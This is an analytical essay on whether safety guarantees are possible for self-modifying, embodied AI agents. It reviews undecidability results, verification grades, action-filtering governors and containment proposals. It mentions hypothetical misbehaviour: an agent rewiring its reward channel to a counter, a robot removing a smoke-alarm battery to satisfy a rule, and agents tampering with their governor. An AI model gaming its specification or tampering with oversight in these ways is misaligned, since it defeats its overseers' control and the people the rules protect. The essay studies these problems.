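# Can Friendly AI be guaranteed for embodied, self-organising agents?

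## The claim, and what would count as a guarantee

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the good of humanity. The American researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in 2001. People have disagreed ever since about how sure anyone could be, before switching such a system on, that it will behave as intended. Some hope for something close to a mathematical proof, while others hold that no proof is possible for machines that have a body, learn from an open world and reorganise themselves as they learn.

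*Safe Baby AGI*, a short 2015 paper by Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, argues for the impossibility view. They call an artificial general intelligence (AGI) "general" only if it can handle environments its designers did not foresee. They reason that such a system will have to be a learning controller in a closed loop, in which its actions change the world and it learns from what it then perceives. Because the world is partly random, the system's design and initial state do not fully determine what it does, so they conclude that nobody can give a mathematical or logical guarantee of its safety.

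The conclusion rests on the limits that any intelligent system faces. Computation takes energy, hardware and time, and good decisions take knowledge. A system could draw infinitely many inferences from what it knows, but it has time for only a few. Even a very powerful AI will therefore sometimes be wrong, because it lacked a fact or pursued the wrong inferences. Pei Wang, the third author, calls this general condition "insufficient knowledge and resources", meaning that an intelligent system must always act with too little information, time and computing power to be sure that it is right. The three authors add that such a system also adapts. What it does in a new situation depends mostly on how its experiences have shaped its original motivations and knowledge, so even someone with the full source code could not predict its behaviour over the middle to long term.

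Bieger and colleagues move quickly from prediction to proof, though the two are different. A lift's passengers, not its design, determine which floors it visits. An engineer can still prove that the lift never moves with its doors open, because the proof covers every sequence of button presses without predicting any of them. To show that guarantees are impossible for learning agents, one has to show that no worthwhile rule holds across all the experiences they might have. Showing that experience shapes them is not enough. Whether a guarantee is possible then depends largely on which rule people have in mind and how strong an assurance they would accept.

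### Friendly AI and assurance before the first run

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published by the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as AI that acts to benefit humans and does not harm them. He applied the term to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns outward behaviour and leaves the inner workings open. Because it also covers systems far beyond the human level, he ruled out any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such a method might work well for a time but would then fail completely.

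Yudkowsky explained his caution with the example of a toll bridge. A careful forecaster of the bridge's revenue assumes that half as many drivers will come as expected, while a careful engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to be cautious in the engineer's way. They should assume that an AI could go from the start of self-improvement to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it could hold physical power nobody can balance, and that nobody will be able to shut down a faulty first version. He therefore required designers to "get it right the first time", meaning that the first version to exceed the human level must not make an irrecoverable error.

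Yudkowsky's historical example was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new problem-solving rules, including rules for finding rules. Before the first atomic test, physicists took seriously the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, allegedly at odds of three in a million, and three of them later wrote a paper working through the calculation. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had ever regarded Eurisko as a risk. Eurisko was a new kind of system, and when Lenat switched it on, the only safeguard was that runaway improvement happened to be impossible.

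Still, the 2001 text sets a comparative standard and does not demand proof. The risk of failure should be lower than the risk that a human mind, copied into a computer and improved to superintelligence, would go morally wrong. If it is not clearly lower, the difference between the two risks should be small compared with the danger of a planetary disaster from biological warfare or military nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wrote that nothing could be guaranteed about how a primitive AI without real understanding would behave after a runaway improvement, and near the end he conceded that "the risk cannot be eliminated". He later admitted, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that when he first took up Friendly AI he had not emotionally believed that it could fail.

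By 2005 Yudkowsky was asking for much more. In his mailing-list post *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005), assurance meant having an accurate model of the AI that puts essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes, given the starting code, the starting data and chips that work as their designer said. He proposed to define Friendliness technically as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An invariant is a property that stays true through every change. The optimiser here is a goal-seeking system that keeps rewriting itself into a better one. He also wanted the calculation to include hardware faults, and cited Eric Drexler's design for a molecular computer with a failure probability of 10^-64. Even this ideal gives a probability very close to 1, not certainty, and it depends on the stated assumptions.

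He and his circle thought good odds were not enough because the AI would keep rewriting itself. Michael Wilson, an AI developer, pointed out on another mailing list that a flaw in the original theory is likely to carry the goal system away from anything humans want unless the AI repairs it quickly and correctly. He preferred provable Friendliness wherever it was available, with layers of redundancy on top. Simple arithmetic supports this preference. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the goals, the probability that at least one of a thousand rewrites spoils them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep the total risk under a limit ε however many rewrites follow, the risk of each rewrite has to shrink, for example as ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on.

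That total appears in the conditions Yudkowsky set in March 2006 for proving stable Friendliness impossible, which *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes. Yudkowsky would accept either of two results. The first is that an AI cannot copy itself onto new hardware, or modify itself on its current hardware, while keeping the system that determines what it is trying to accomplish knowably stable and the total probability of failure over many rounds below a low bound. The second is that nobody can tie the AI's decisions, knowably, stably and with a similar bound, to the consequences its programmers intended, as represented in the AI's changing model of the world.

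To meet either of Yudkowsky's conditions, a proof must show that nobody can keep failure within even a small, known limit. Showing that certainty is impossible is not enough. Bieger and colleagues make the weaker claim that nobody can give a mathematical guarantee, and they could be right even if neither condition is met.

Yudkowsky was also wary of the word "impossible". In passages that Yampolskiy reproduces, Yudkowsky distinguishes between proving something impossible from stated axioms and the much weaker "I can't see any way to do that". He observes that anyone who calls Friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, responds by trying to establish impossibility in the strict sense. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that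 repeatedly improves itself, and places the burden of proof on those who think that people can control it.

### A household robot

A simpler machine raises the same issues. Suppose a family with a small child and a cat buys a robot with wheels, two arms, cameras and microphones. Its makers have given it a way to learn, a little starting knowledge and the goal of keeping the household well. This is its only final goal, meaning a goal held for its own sake. It has to learn everything else once it is in the house.

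The robot is an embodied agent, because it senses and acts through a physical body and its actions change what it senses next. If it moves the child's chair today, it will find the chair in a different place tomorrow. It is also self-organising, because its internal structure, including what it pursues, forms through its own activity and experience. It forms concepts nobody gave it, such as "the drawer that sticks", merges skills, drops the ones it never uses and rewrites parts of its own planner. It also adopts derived goals, such as keeping the floor dry or its battery charged, which it holds because it takes them to serve some other goal. Finally, it is a general learner, because its makers built it to learn in homes they had never seen.

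Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a domestic robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. He meant the example as a reason for optimism. One such incident would put the whole industry out of business, so manufacturers have a strong motive to build robots that understand what people value. Yampolskiy lists this among the arguments that control is feasible.

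A fixed program that plays noughts and crosses is at the other extreme. Yampolskiy grants that people can verify such a program from its source code and that it is fully controllable and safe. Verification is feasible because nine squares with three possible contents give at most 3^9, or 19,683, boards, and a checker can go through them all.

A language model whose weights are frozen after training falls somewhere in the middle. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Once the developer stops adjusting them, the same input text yields the same probabilities for the next word, apart from small numerical differences, and a conversation affects the model only through the text in front of it. Nobody can go through all its possible inputs. But the object under study holds still, and a test run on Monday concerns the same function that users will meet on Friday.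 Two household robots from the same production line, six months after delivery, may share very little beyond their original code. (Developers blur this contrast when they let a frozen model keep notes and read them back later, because experience then influences its behaviour although no weight has changed.)

A policy is the rule that maps an agent's history of perceptions and actions to its next action. By this definition, however, the robot has a single fixed policy from the day it leaves the factory. Its starting program and its history together determine what it has learned, how it has rewritten itself and what it does next, provided that the history includes any random draws and nothing damages the hardware. The noughts-and-crosses program also responds to experience, since its moves depend on its opponent's. So dependence on experience, which Bieger and colleagues emphasise, does not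 by itself distinguish the robot from the game program. The two differ because the game program contains a complete representation of everything relevant to the game, whereas safety for the robot involves children, cats and kitchens, which its program does not represent completely. Nobody can list the histories a home might produce, either.

### Four grades of guarantee

A guarantee is an assurance, given before the agent runs, that it will behave safely. Guarantees vary in strength, and people who disagree about whether one is possible often have different strengths in mind.

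The strictest kind of guarantee is a theorem about the agent's actions. If π is the robot's policy and *h* is a history, the makers prove that the action π(*h*) satisfies some rule for every possible *h*. They might prove that the program never commands an arm speed above 25 centimetres a second while the distance sensor reads less than a metre. The theorem needs no assumption about the house, and for the same reason it doesn't establish whether the sensor registers a cat.

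*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute's programme, raises two doubts that remain even here: a proof of Friendliness may contain a mistake, and any working AGI will have to stray far from the mathematics its designers started with. Supporters reply that designers have to plan for proof from the beginning. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI made a comparison, which he admitted was imperfect, with autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees about behaviour choose a very different architecture from the one that would take the least effort. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a massive kluge of machine learning and narrow algorithms, which nobody would build with safety in mind.

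A theorem relative to a world model goes further, because it is about what bodies do instead of which commands the robot issues. A world model is a description of the environment from which one can compute the effects of actions. The makers specify a set *M* of such descriptions and prove that a robot following π never enters a harmful state in any environment in *M*. They could then promise that the arm will never strike anyone with more than a certain force, provided that the floor, the motors, the sensors and the people in the room behave as the model describes.

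A bound on the probability of harm limits how often things go wrong without ruling it out. The makers state that P(harm within time *T*) ≤ ε when the robot works in homes drawn from a distribution *D*. For example, they might state that the chance of a serious injury over ten years in an ordinary household is below one in a million. To specify *D*, someone has to know which homes are likely. Yampolskiy thinks a "probabilistically safe system" is the most anyone will achieve, and he considers it inadequate where human extinction is a possible outcome. Yudkowsky's two conditions treat a low enough bound as success. Much of their disagreement is over whether such a bound counts as a solution.

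The last grade is evidence from tests. Suppose two hundred robots each work a thousand hours in trial kitchens and injure nobody. This record puts a bound on the future injury rate only with further assumptions. After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Treating each hour as an independent trial, that is 1.5 injuries per 100,000 hours. A robot that works eight hours a day for ten years runs for about 29,000 hours, so the trials are compatible with roughly a one-in-three chance that it injures someone in that time. This calculation also assumes that homes resemble the trial kitchens and that the robot stays as it was during the trials, whereas the makers of a general learner intend it to work in unfamiliar settings and to keep learning.

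Assurances differ in what they cover as well as in how firm they are. Verification shows that an agent's actions always satisfy a stated rule, while validation shows that satisfying the rule produces the outcomes people want. Suppose a robot's makers want to prevent kitchen fires and prove that the smoke alarm will never sound while the robot is cooking. The robot could satisfy that rule by removing the alarm's battery, which would do nothing to prevent a fire.

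Yudkowsky gave a similar example in his 2005 post. Someone might build a self-improving version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, and prove that it always keeps the invariant "maximize reward channel". The agent might then alter the reward channel to refer to an easily incremented internal counter instead of the big green button its programmers had in mind, and still satisfy the formal definition. Yudkowsky wrote, "The result would obey the theorem, but you would have proved something unhelpful." He therefore divided the work on Friendly AI into four problems. Verification covers finding a class of provable invariants and building a system that proves it obeys one. Validation covers translating a human intention into an invariant and having a good intention in the first place. He wanted near-certainty for the circuits but hoped for a probability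 of, say, 90% for the translation, which would leave a one-in-ten chance that the system provably obeys the wrong invariant.

### The argument in numbered form

The case against guarantees draws on several authors, and no single text contains all of it. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The agent's goals change with experience.
2. The agent changes itself, including its program and its ways of representing the world.
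3. Nobody can fully model the world in which the agent acts.
4. The agent may acquire ends of its own, which nobody gave it.
5. Therefore nobody can prove, before the agent runs, that it will be safe.

Bieger and colleagues make all three claims, about changing goals, self-change and an unknown world, though they mention self-improvement only as something the designers may add. Wang has argued separately and at greater length that a learning system's derived goals drift away from the goals it started with. By contrast, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, the numerical measures of what they pursue, from modification. If he is right, the premise that goals change fails for some of the agents that worry people most.

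The idea that an agent may acquire ends of its own has a different source: comparisons between intelligent systems and living things that maintain themselves. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, describes any open-endedly intelligent system as balancing a drive to survive and keep its boundaries against a drive to grow into forms that its earlier self could not comprehend. He still looks for ways such a system could preserve certain critical invariants as it changes, so accepting the fourth premise evidently does not require giving up on invariants.

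The premises also threaten different grades of guarantee. An unmodellable world does not affect a theorem about commands and sensor readings, but it undermines a theorem that assumes the world matches a model. Changing goals and new ends do not affect a theorem that already covers every history, including those in which the agent learns. Self-modification matters to such a theorem when the agent can rewrite the part of the program on which the proof depends. Almost any change weakens test evidence.

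The conclusion also does not follow from the four premises alone. Suppose the robot's motors are too weak to move its arms faster than walking pace. Its goals and planner may change, the house may be unpredictable, and the robot may come to want things nobody intended, but the limit on arm speed still holds until somebody fits new motors. This is a real guarantee, but a weak one, because a slow arm can still pour bleach into the soup. The argument must also show that any rule strong enough to count as safety depends on something the premises allow to vary. Its proponents seldom spell out this step, and I know of no short way to settle it in general.

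Even a sound argument of this form would show only that nobody can prove the agent safe, not that the agent will do harm. The same premises make it just as hard to prove that it will. Bieger and colleagues distinguish these two claims, and expect that an AGI with a suitable upbringing could turn out well. Ali Minai, writing ten years later, settles for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone affected. Yampolskiy goes much further, writing that without an effective safety programme, misaligned AI is an "almost guaranteed event" with the potential to cause an existential catastrophe. He also predicts that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail.

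His support for this includes the claim that the first AGI will in effect be chosen at random from the designs that are easiest to build, very few of which are safe. This is a claim about how engineers choose designs, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about unprovability. The makers of the household robot, at least, would not choose at random, because they would discard prototypes that hurt people. How reassuring this is depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Families leave their children every week with babysitters whom nobody has proved safe, and a robot that scalds someone can go back to the factory. Yudkowsky, however, was thinking of a system that nobody could withdraw after it failed.

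## What undecidability theorems rule out

Some writers have tried to settle the question without any of the four premises, using theorems from the 1930s and 1950s about what one computer program can determine about another. These theorems assume nothing about bodies, changing goals or an unfamiliar world. If they ruled out guarantees for every capable program, they would also rule out guarantees for the household robot, and the longer argument would be unnecessary.

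### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In the 1930s, the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single program can always tell, from the text of a program and its input, whether that program will finish or run for ever.

Suppose such a program, HALTS, existed, and that it always finished and always answered correctly. A programmer could then write CONTRARY, which takes the text of a program *p* and uses HALTS to check whether *p* would finish if given its own text as input. CONTRARY loops forever if HALTS returns yes and stops if HALTS returns no. When CONTRARY is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what HALTS predicts, so HALTS is wrong about at least this program. The same construction produces a counterexample to any improved version of HALTS.

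A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure always finishes with the right answer for every program. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that any question that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. His theorem covers whether a program ever outputs the letter X, but not whether it has fewer than a thousand lines, which depends on the program's text and can be checked by counting.

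To prove this, suppose a program called CHECK could decide some property of this kind, and suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite one.) Let *q* be a program that has the property. For any program *T* and input *I*, we can write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result and then behaves exactly like *q*. If *T* finishes, the new program has the property. If *T* runs for ever, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks it. CHECK would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

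### Jilk's theorem and a gap in its proof

Jilk (2016) applied Rice's theorem to agents in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. He objected to the "language of certainty" in writing about AI risk, such as "guarantee" and "prove", and wanted a formal setting general enough to test claims that use it.

In each cycle of his model, an agent performs one action from a set *Y* and then receives one percept from a set *X*, so after *n* cycles its history is *y*₁*x*₁*y*₂*x*₂…*y*ₙ*x*ₙ. Somebody chooses a set *G* of Good histories, and all others are Bad. A policy *P* passes verification if, after every history in *G*, the action it picks keeps the history in *G* whatever percept follows. For the household robot, *G* might contain every history in which it never moves an arm fast just after its distance sensor has read less than a metre.

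Jilk requires *G* to be non-trivial and viable. Non-trivial means that some histories are Good and some are Bad. Viability is supposed to ensure that an agent that has behaved well so far always has a Good action available. He claims that, for any such *G*, no procedure can decide for every policy whether it passes. His proof constructs one policy that passes and one that fails, then applies Rice's theorem.

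The construction of the passing policy has a gap. By Jilk's formal definition, *G* is viable if the empty history is Good and if, for every Good history and every next percept, some action keeps the history Good. But the agent acts before the percept arrives, so to pass it needs a single action that is Good whichever percept follows. The definition guarantees only that each percept has a suitable action, and that action may differ between percepts.

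Suppose that in each cycle the agent calls heads or tails and then sees a coin land, and that *G* contains the histories in which every call was right. This *G* is non-trivial, and it is viable by Jilk's definition because there is a correct call for each way the coin can land. Yet no policy passes, because whatever the agent calls first, the coin may land the other way. A program that outputs "no" for every policy is therefore always right, so the verification problem for this *G* is decidable and the theorem as Jilk states it is false.

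Two further conditions repair it. (Neither the coin example nor the repair appears in Jilk's paper.) One is consequence-independence, which Jilk defines but leaves out of his theorem. *G* is consequence-independent if the final percept, which arrives after the last action, does not affect whether the history is Good. An action that is Good for one percept is then Good for all of them, so a Good action exists when the agent has to choose.

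The other condition is that some computable policy passes. Rice's theorem is about functions that programs compute, so it isn't enough for a Good action to exist at every step. A program must also be able to find it. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, the rule could require the agent to answer "yes" in cycle *n* if program *n* halts and "no" if it doesn't. Exactly one action is Good in each cycle, whatever the next percept is, but an agent that always obeyed this rule would solve the halting problem. Again no program passes, so the answer to whether a given program passes is always "no". If *G* is decidable and a Good action always exists, a program can find one by trying the possible actions in turn.

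The proof works when both conditions hold. A passing program exists by assumption. Any Bad history contains an action that first led out of *G*, and a program that performs this action every time fails. Some programs pass and some fail, so Rice's theorem applies. The repair narrows the result little in practice, since an ordinary rule about commands, such as a speed limit, meets both conditions.

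Safety is undecidable even for robots that always respond promptly. This matters because Rice's theorem also covers programs that freeze and never choose an action, and a frozen robot is seldom the danger people have in mind. For any program *T* and input *I*, we can build a robot that in cycle *n* runs *T* on *I* for *n* steps, then does nothing if *T* has not finished and pours bleach into someone's soup if it has. This robot is safe exactly if *T* runs forever on *I*, so a procedure that could sort all such robots into safe and unsafe would solve the halting problem.

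### One verifier for all agents, or one agent

The repaired theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right verdict on every agent, but still allows a correct verdict on a particular agent. Jilk makes this point himself with the example of an agent that never acts, which is provably harmless if the rules permit doing nothing.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in pure mathematics that illustrates the difference between deciding whether any program halts and deciding it for particular programs. Among Turing machines (Turing's abstract model of a computer) with five working states, the one known to write the most symbols before halting takes 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 there were still about 40 five-state machines that people believed would never halt, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy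 Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and confirmed the record. No general method for the halting problem exists, but the collaboration only needed arguments that covered these machines.

Proof has a corresponding limit: for any fixed set of true axioms, some of the bleach robots are harmless but cannot be proved harmless from those axioms. If all the harmless ones could be, one could again solve the halting problem by running *T* while listing all the proofs, until either *T* halted or a proof appeared that it never halts. This limit is not a serious problem for the makers of household robots, because they choose what to build and would have no reason to build a robot of this kind.

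A checker could also search for a week for a proof that an agent stays in *G*, approve the agent if it finds one, and reject it otherwise. It would never approve a Bad agent, but it would reject some Good ones. Because of undecidability, the same is true of any checker that always finishes and never approves a Bad agent. How much this matters depends on whether the checker can approve any design intelligent enough to be useful, and neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's bears on that.

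Jilk expects few developers to attempt a proof, because of the labour involved. They would need a new proof for every change to the code, and for a learning system the proof would have to cover every possible history of percepts. Yudkowsky had pointed to microprocessors as evidence that engineers can prove large designs correct. Jilk replies that a chip's specification stays stable during design because people have built chips before, whereas the design of a general intelligence will keep changing as its developers find out what works. This is a reasonable worry about labour, which better proof tools would reduce, but it doesn't show that proof is impossible.

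### A filter on the robot's actions

Jilk also describes a way to avoid proving anything about the part that learns. A "deontological governor" is a program that sits between the agent and its motors. It takes the history so far and the agent's proposed action. If the action keeps the history in *G*, the governor passes it on. Otherwise it substitutes one that does, if necessary by trying every action in *Y*. The makers prove the governor correct once. The agent can then learn, change its goals and rewrite its planner, and the theorem about its actions still holds as long as every command goes through the governor.

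The conditions from the repair also apply here. A governor has to judge an action before its result is known, so *G* must be decidable, and no governor could enforce the coin-calling rule. Viability is also harder to ensure than it may seem. Suppose the robot must never drop a pan and must never hold a hot one for more than a minute. If it picks up a hot pan when every surface is full, it will have to break one of the rules after a minute. *G* must therefore exclude picking up the pan, but a governor that only checks each action against a list of prohibitions would allow it. Jilk adds that new sensors or motors require new rules, and that the rules must forbid tampering with the governor.

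The problem is more serious for agents that build other agents. If the robot can write the control software for a second robot, its rules might allow this only when the second robot will also stay in *G*. To enforce that rule exactly, the governor would have to decide the question the theorem shows to be undecidable. Jilk considers requiring every successor to carry the same governor. Successors would then need the same inputs and outputs, with the same meanings, and he doubts that a program could always tell from a series of actions whether the agent is installing the governor properly.

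A more cautious governor could refuse every successor without a checkable proof of safety. It would block some safe improvements, but the theorem allows for that. Löb's theorem is relevant to the separate problem of whether an agent can rely on such proofs when its successor reasons the same way it does.

So the makers of a fixed robot with a governor can have the strictest kind of guarantee. Jilk would still deny that they have shown the outcomes to be good, but his argument is about the physical world and does not rely on Rice's theorem.

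### The harming problem

In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem to harm. They consider a procedure that would decide, for any program *R* and input *D*, whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. Given a program *T* and an input *I*, one can write a program that first runs *T* on *I*, isolated from the world, and then executes an instruction that harms humans. This program harms humans exactly if *T* halts on *I*, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. Since the halting problem is undecidable, the "harming problem" is too.

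Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine can simulate every Turing machine, that the state of the world can supply any input, and that the machine's language contains an instruction that harms humans. They conclude that nobody can compute a containment strategy, which would stop the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise.

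The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions alone, because a machine can simulate every program without acting on what it simulates. If a governor placed behind the machine always blocks the harmful instruction, the machine can still compute anything computable, and nobody has to solve the halting problem to know that the instruction never gets through. The definition of containment also requires a strategy to allow harmless actions as well as block harmful ones. A strategy that blocks every action may be useless, but it prevents all harm by the machine and fails the definition only because it blocks harmless actions too.

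Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that engineers already verify programs in restricted classes, such as those for train scheduling. They reply that a superintelligence will run on software in a Turing-complete language (one in which people can write any program at all), will have powerful sensors and will take the state of the world as its input. The point about language proves little, since people can write a noughts-and-crosses program in a Turing-complete language and still check it on every possible board. The dependence on the state of the world is a more serious problem. A real robot has no single instruction for harming humans, because the same motor command can be harmless in one kitchen and deadly in another, and someone has to specify when it is harmful. But this difficulty comes from the world, and would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

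### Machines that must stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) read the same theorems more hopefully in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that a computable judge already exists, a function that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They then show, much as Turing did, that no verifier can decide for every AI whether the judge will always approve. An AI that contained a copy of the verifier could run it on its own code and do the opposite of what the verifier predicted. In their view, this limit applies to arbitrary AIs, but developers can start from a finite set of components and operations proven to behave well and combine them into an unlimited number of systems that inherit those proofs.

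Melo and colleagues' simplest case is a neural network that makes a fixed number of calculations and stops. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and in principle one could use the judge to check them all. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 dots allows 2^10,000 inputs, or about 10^3010, which is too many to check in practice. They therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless dummy. This is Jilk's governor in a different setting, and it works for any system that always finishes its calculation.

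The difficulty returns when a system contains a loop that may never end. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which may never happen unless the developers impose a limit. An agent that calls the model repeatedly has an outer loop with the same problem. Melo and colleagues propose that every AI should be guaranteed to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, and that no input should be able to move it out of that state. A counter that cuts off the run would be enough. They claim that once a system is sure to halt, its alignment and other properties become decidable.

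That claim holds only if the system's inputs and its whole working life are also limited. The bleach robot finishes its calculation in every cycle, yet no procedure can sort all such robots into safe and unsafe, because the number of cycles is unlimited. With a fixed limit on both, a checker can in principle go through every possible run. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable scale, which is generous, since a computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years.

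Melo and colleagues also propose making the agent halt by giving it a utility *U* = *R* − *C*(*t*), in which the penalty *C* for running for time *t* eventually outweighs any reward *R*. This is weaker than a counter, which stops the machine regardless of its utility function, because the penalty works only if the agent calculates correctly and can switch itself off. They acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable without making any system aligned, and that in practice the main difficulty is writing the judge.

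In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that exhaustive search can check any single finite system, though the search may take impractically long. But he argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that covers every finite configuration it might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no algorithm can provide such a guarantee.

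The argument works only if the machine can grow without limit. A robot with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* internal states, which include every program it could write into that memory, so it remains one finite machine however often it rewrites itself. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant if the robot can keep adding memory or move onto other computers, and its makers could forbid both.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modification. If a fixed rule for turning programs into their successors makes at least one safe program unsafe, and does not turn a program that never answers anything into a safe one, then no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of keeping the same safety status. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system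 that has stopped changing what it computes.

This conclusion doesn't follow. Gumbau Mezquita's own illustration of a "safe" program is one that gives an answer for every input. Suppose programs modify themselves by a rule that depends on their answer to the input 0. If that answer is even, the next version adds 2 to all its answers. If it is odd, the next version answers only the input 0. This rule meets his conditions because it makes the program that always answers 1 unsafe. But a program that starts by always answering 0 will next always answer 2, then 4, then 6. What it computes changes with every version, and a one-line induction proves that every version answers every input.

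### From one constructed agent to every agent

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2025) goes further and claims to prove that full alignment is impossible. The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2026), describes perfect alignment as mathematically unattainable, particularly for systems general enough to approach AGI. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assume that such systems must be computationally universal, or able to carry out any computation.

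Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues base one argument on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any consistent formal system that has a mechanical list of axioms and can express ordinary arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved within it. They reason that a universal AI will run into such statements, will have to fall back on heuristics and may then act unpredictably. Adding controls only creates a larger system that is also incomplete.

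Gödel's theorem guarantees that some truths lack proofs, but it gives no reason to think that the robot's safety rule is among them. Even if the robot guessed wrongly about every unprovable statement it considered about numbers, a governor that stops the arm when its speed exceeds a limit would still work. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues note that weaker systems such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, are predictable, but they set these aside as too limited for general intelligence. The governor does not need general intelligence, so it can use the weak system while the agent uses the strong one.

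The other argument, in the 2025 paper, starts from the halting problem. The paper constructs a language-model agent that simulates a Turing machine and whose outputs settle to a constant value exactly if that machine halts. It follows that no general method can determine whether agents of this kind settle. This part of the argument is sound, but the paper then extends the result to "any LLM AI agent", which is a quantifier error. No single method works for all agents, but some agents can still be checked individually. For example, an agent that always prints "hello" settles. Settling is also different from being aligned, since an agent might settle on a harmful answer or alternate for ever between two harmless ones.

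Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose letting many misaligned agents with different aims restrain one another. They argue that the probability of all the agents turning harmful together falls exponentially with their number. If each has an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is about 65%, and it rises with every agent added. The remedy therefore depends on the harmless agents being able to stop the harmful one. The journal version also reports ten debates between language models on ethical questions, in which open models changed their stated opinions more readily than proprietary ones. This result may be useful for studying persuasion, but it provides no evidence for the impossibility claim.

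Yampolskiy holds the most general version of the impossibility view, and much of his case lies outside computability theory. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which states that every security system will eventually fail. They offer no proof, but support the claim with a long list of picked locks, prison escapes, counterfeit money and broken cryptographic protocols. They also advise anyone whose system has not yet failed to wait longer, so no observation could count against the claim. Failure is certain in the long run if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but not if the risk shrinks fast enough. The same applies to the risk from each rewrite of a self-improving AI. These past failures are a good reason to doubt that engineers will reduce the risk that fast, but they don't prove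 it impossible.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also suggest reducing the problem of AGI safety to the problem of making a particular human safe, and observe that laws, religion and punishment have failed to do that for millennia. This reduction runs in the wrong direction, because it would show that a method for making humans safe could also make an AGI safe. To show that AGI safety is at least as hard as human safety, they would have to turn the human problem into an AGI problem, as Alfonseca and colleagues turned every halting question into a question about harm. They also overlook that robot makers can put a proven governor between a robot's controller and its actuators, while parents and legislators cannot put one between a person's brain and hands.

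None of the valid proofs here depends on the agent having a body. Rice's theorem applies to payroll software as much as to the household robot, whether or not the robot learns. Engineers still verify particular programs by choosing designs that make a proof possible. Anyone who thinks that embodied, self-organising agents are a special case therefore needs further premises to explain why their builders cannot choose such designs.

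## How experience changes a learning agent's goals

One candidate for such a premise is that a learning agent's goals change as it learns. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, defended it in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. He argued that if this definition is right, nobody can design a "safe AI", just as nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

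He gives the details in the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* and the conference paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012). Both draw on his work on NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a program that reasons from limited experience and never treats its beliefs as certain.

### How a means becomes an end

People give the system its first goals, which Wang calls original goals. A goal such as keeping a household well is too large to achieve in one action, so the system derives smaller goals from it. To derive goal B from goal A, it needs a belief that achieving B will help achieve A. That belief summarises the system's experience so far, and it may be false, or true only in the circumstances the system has met.

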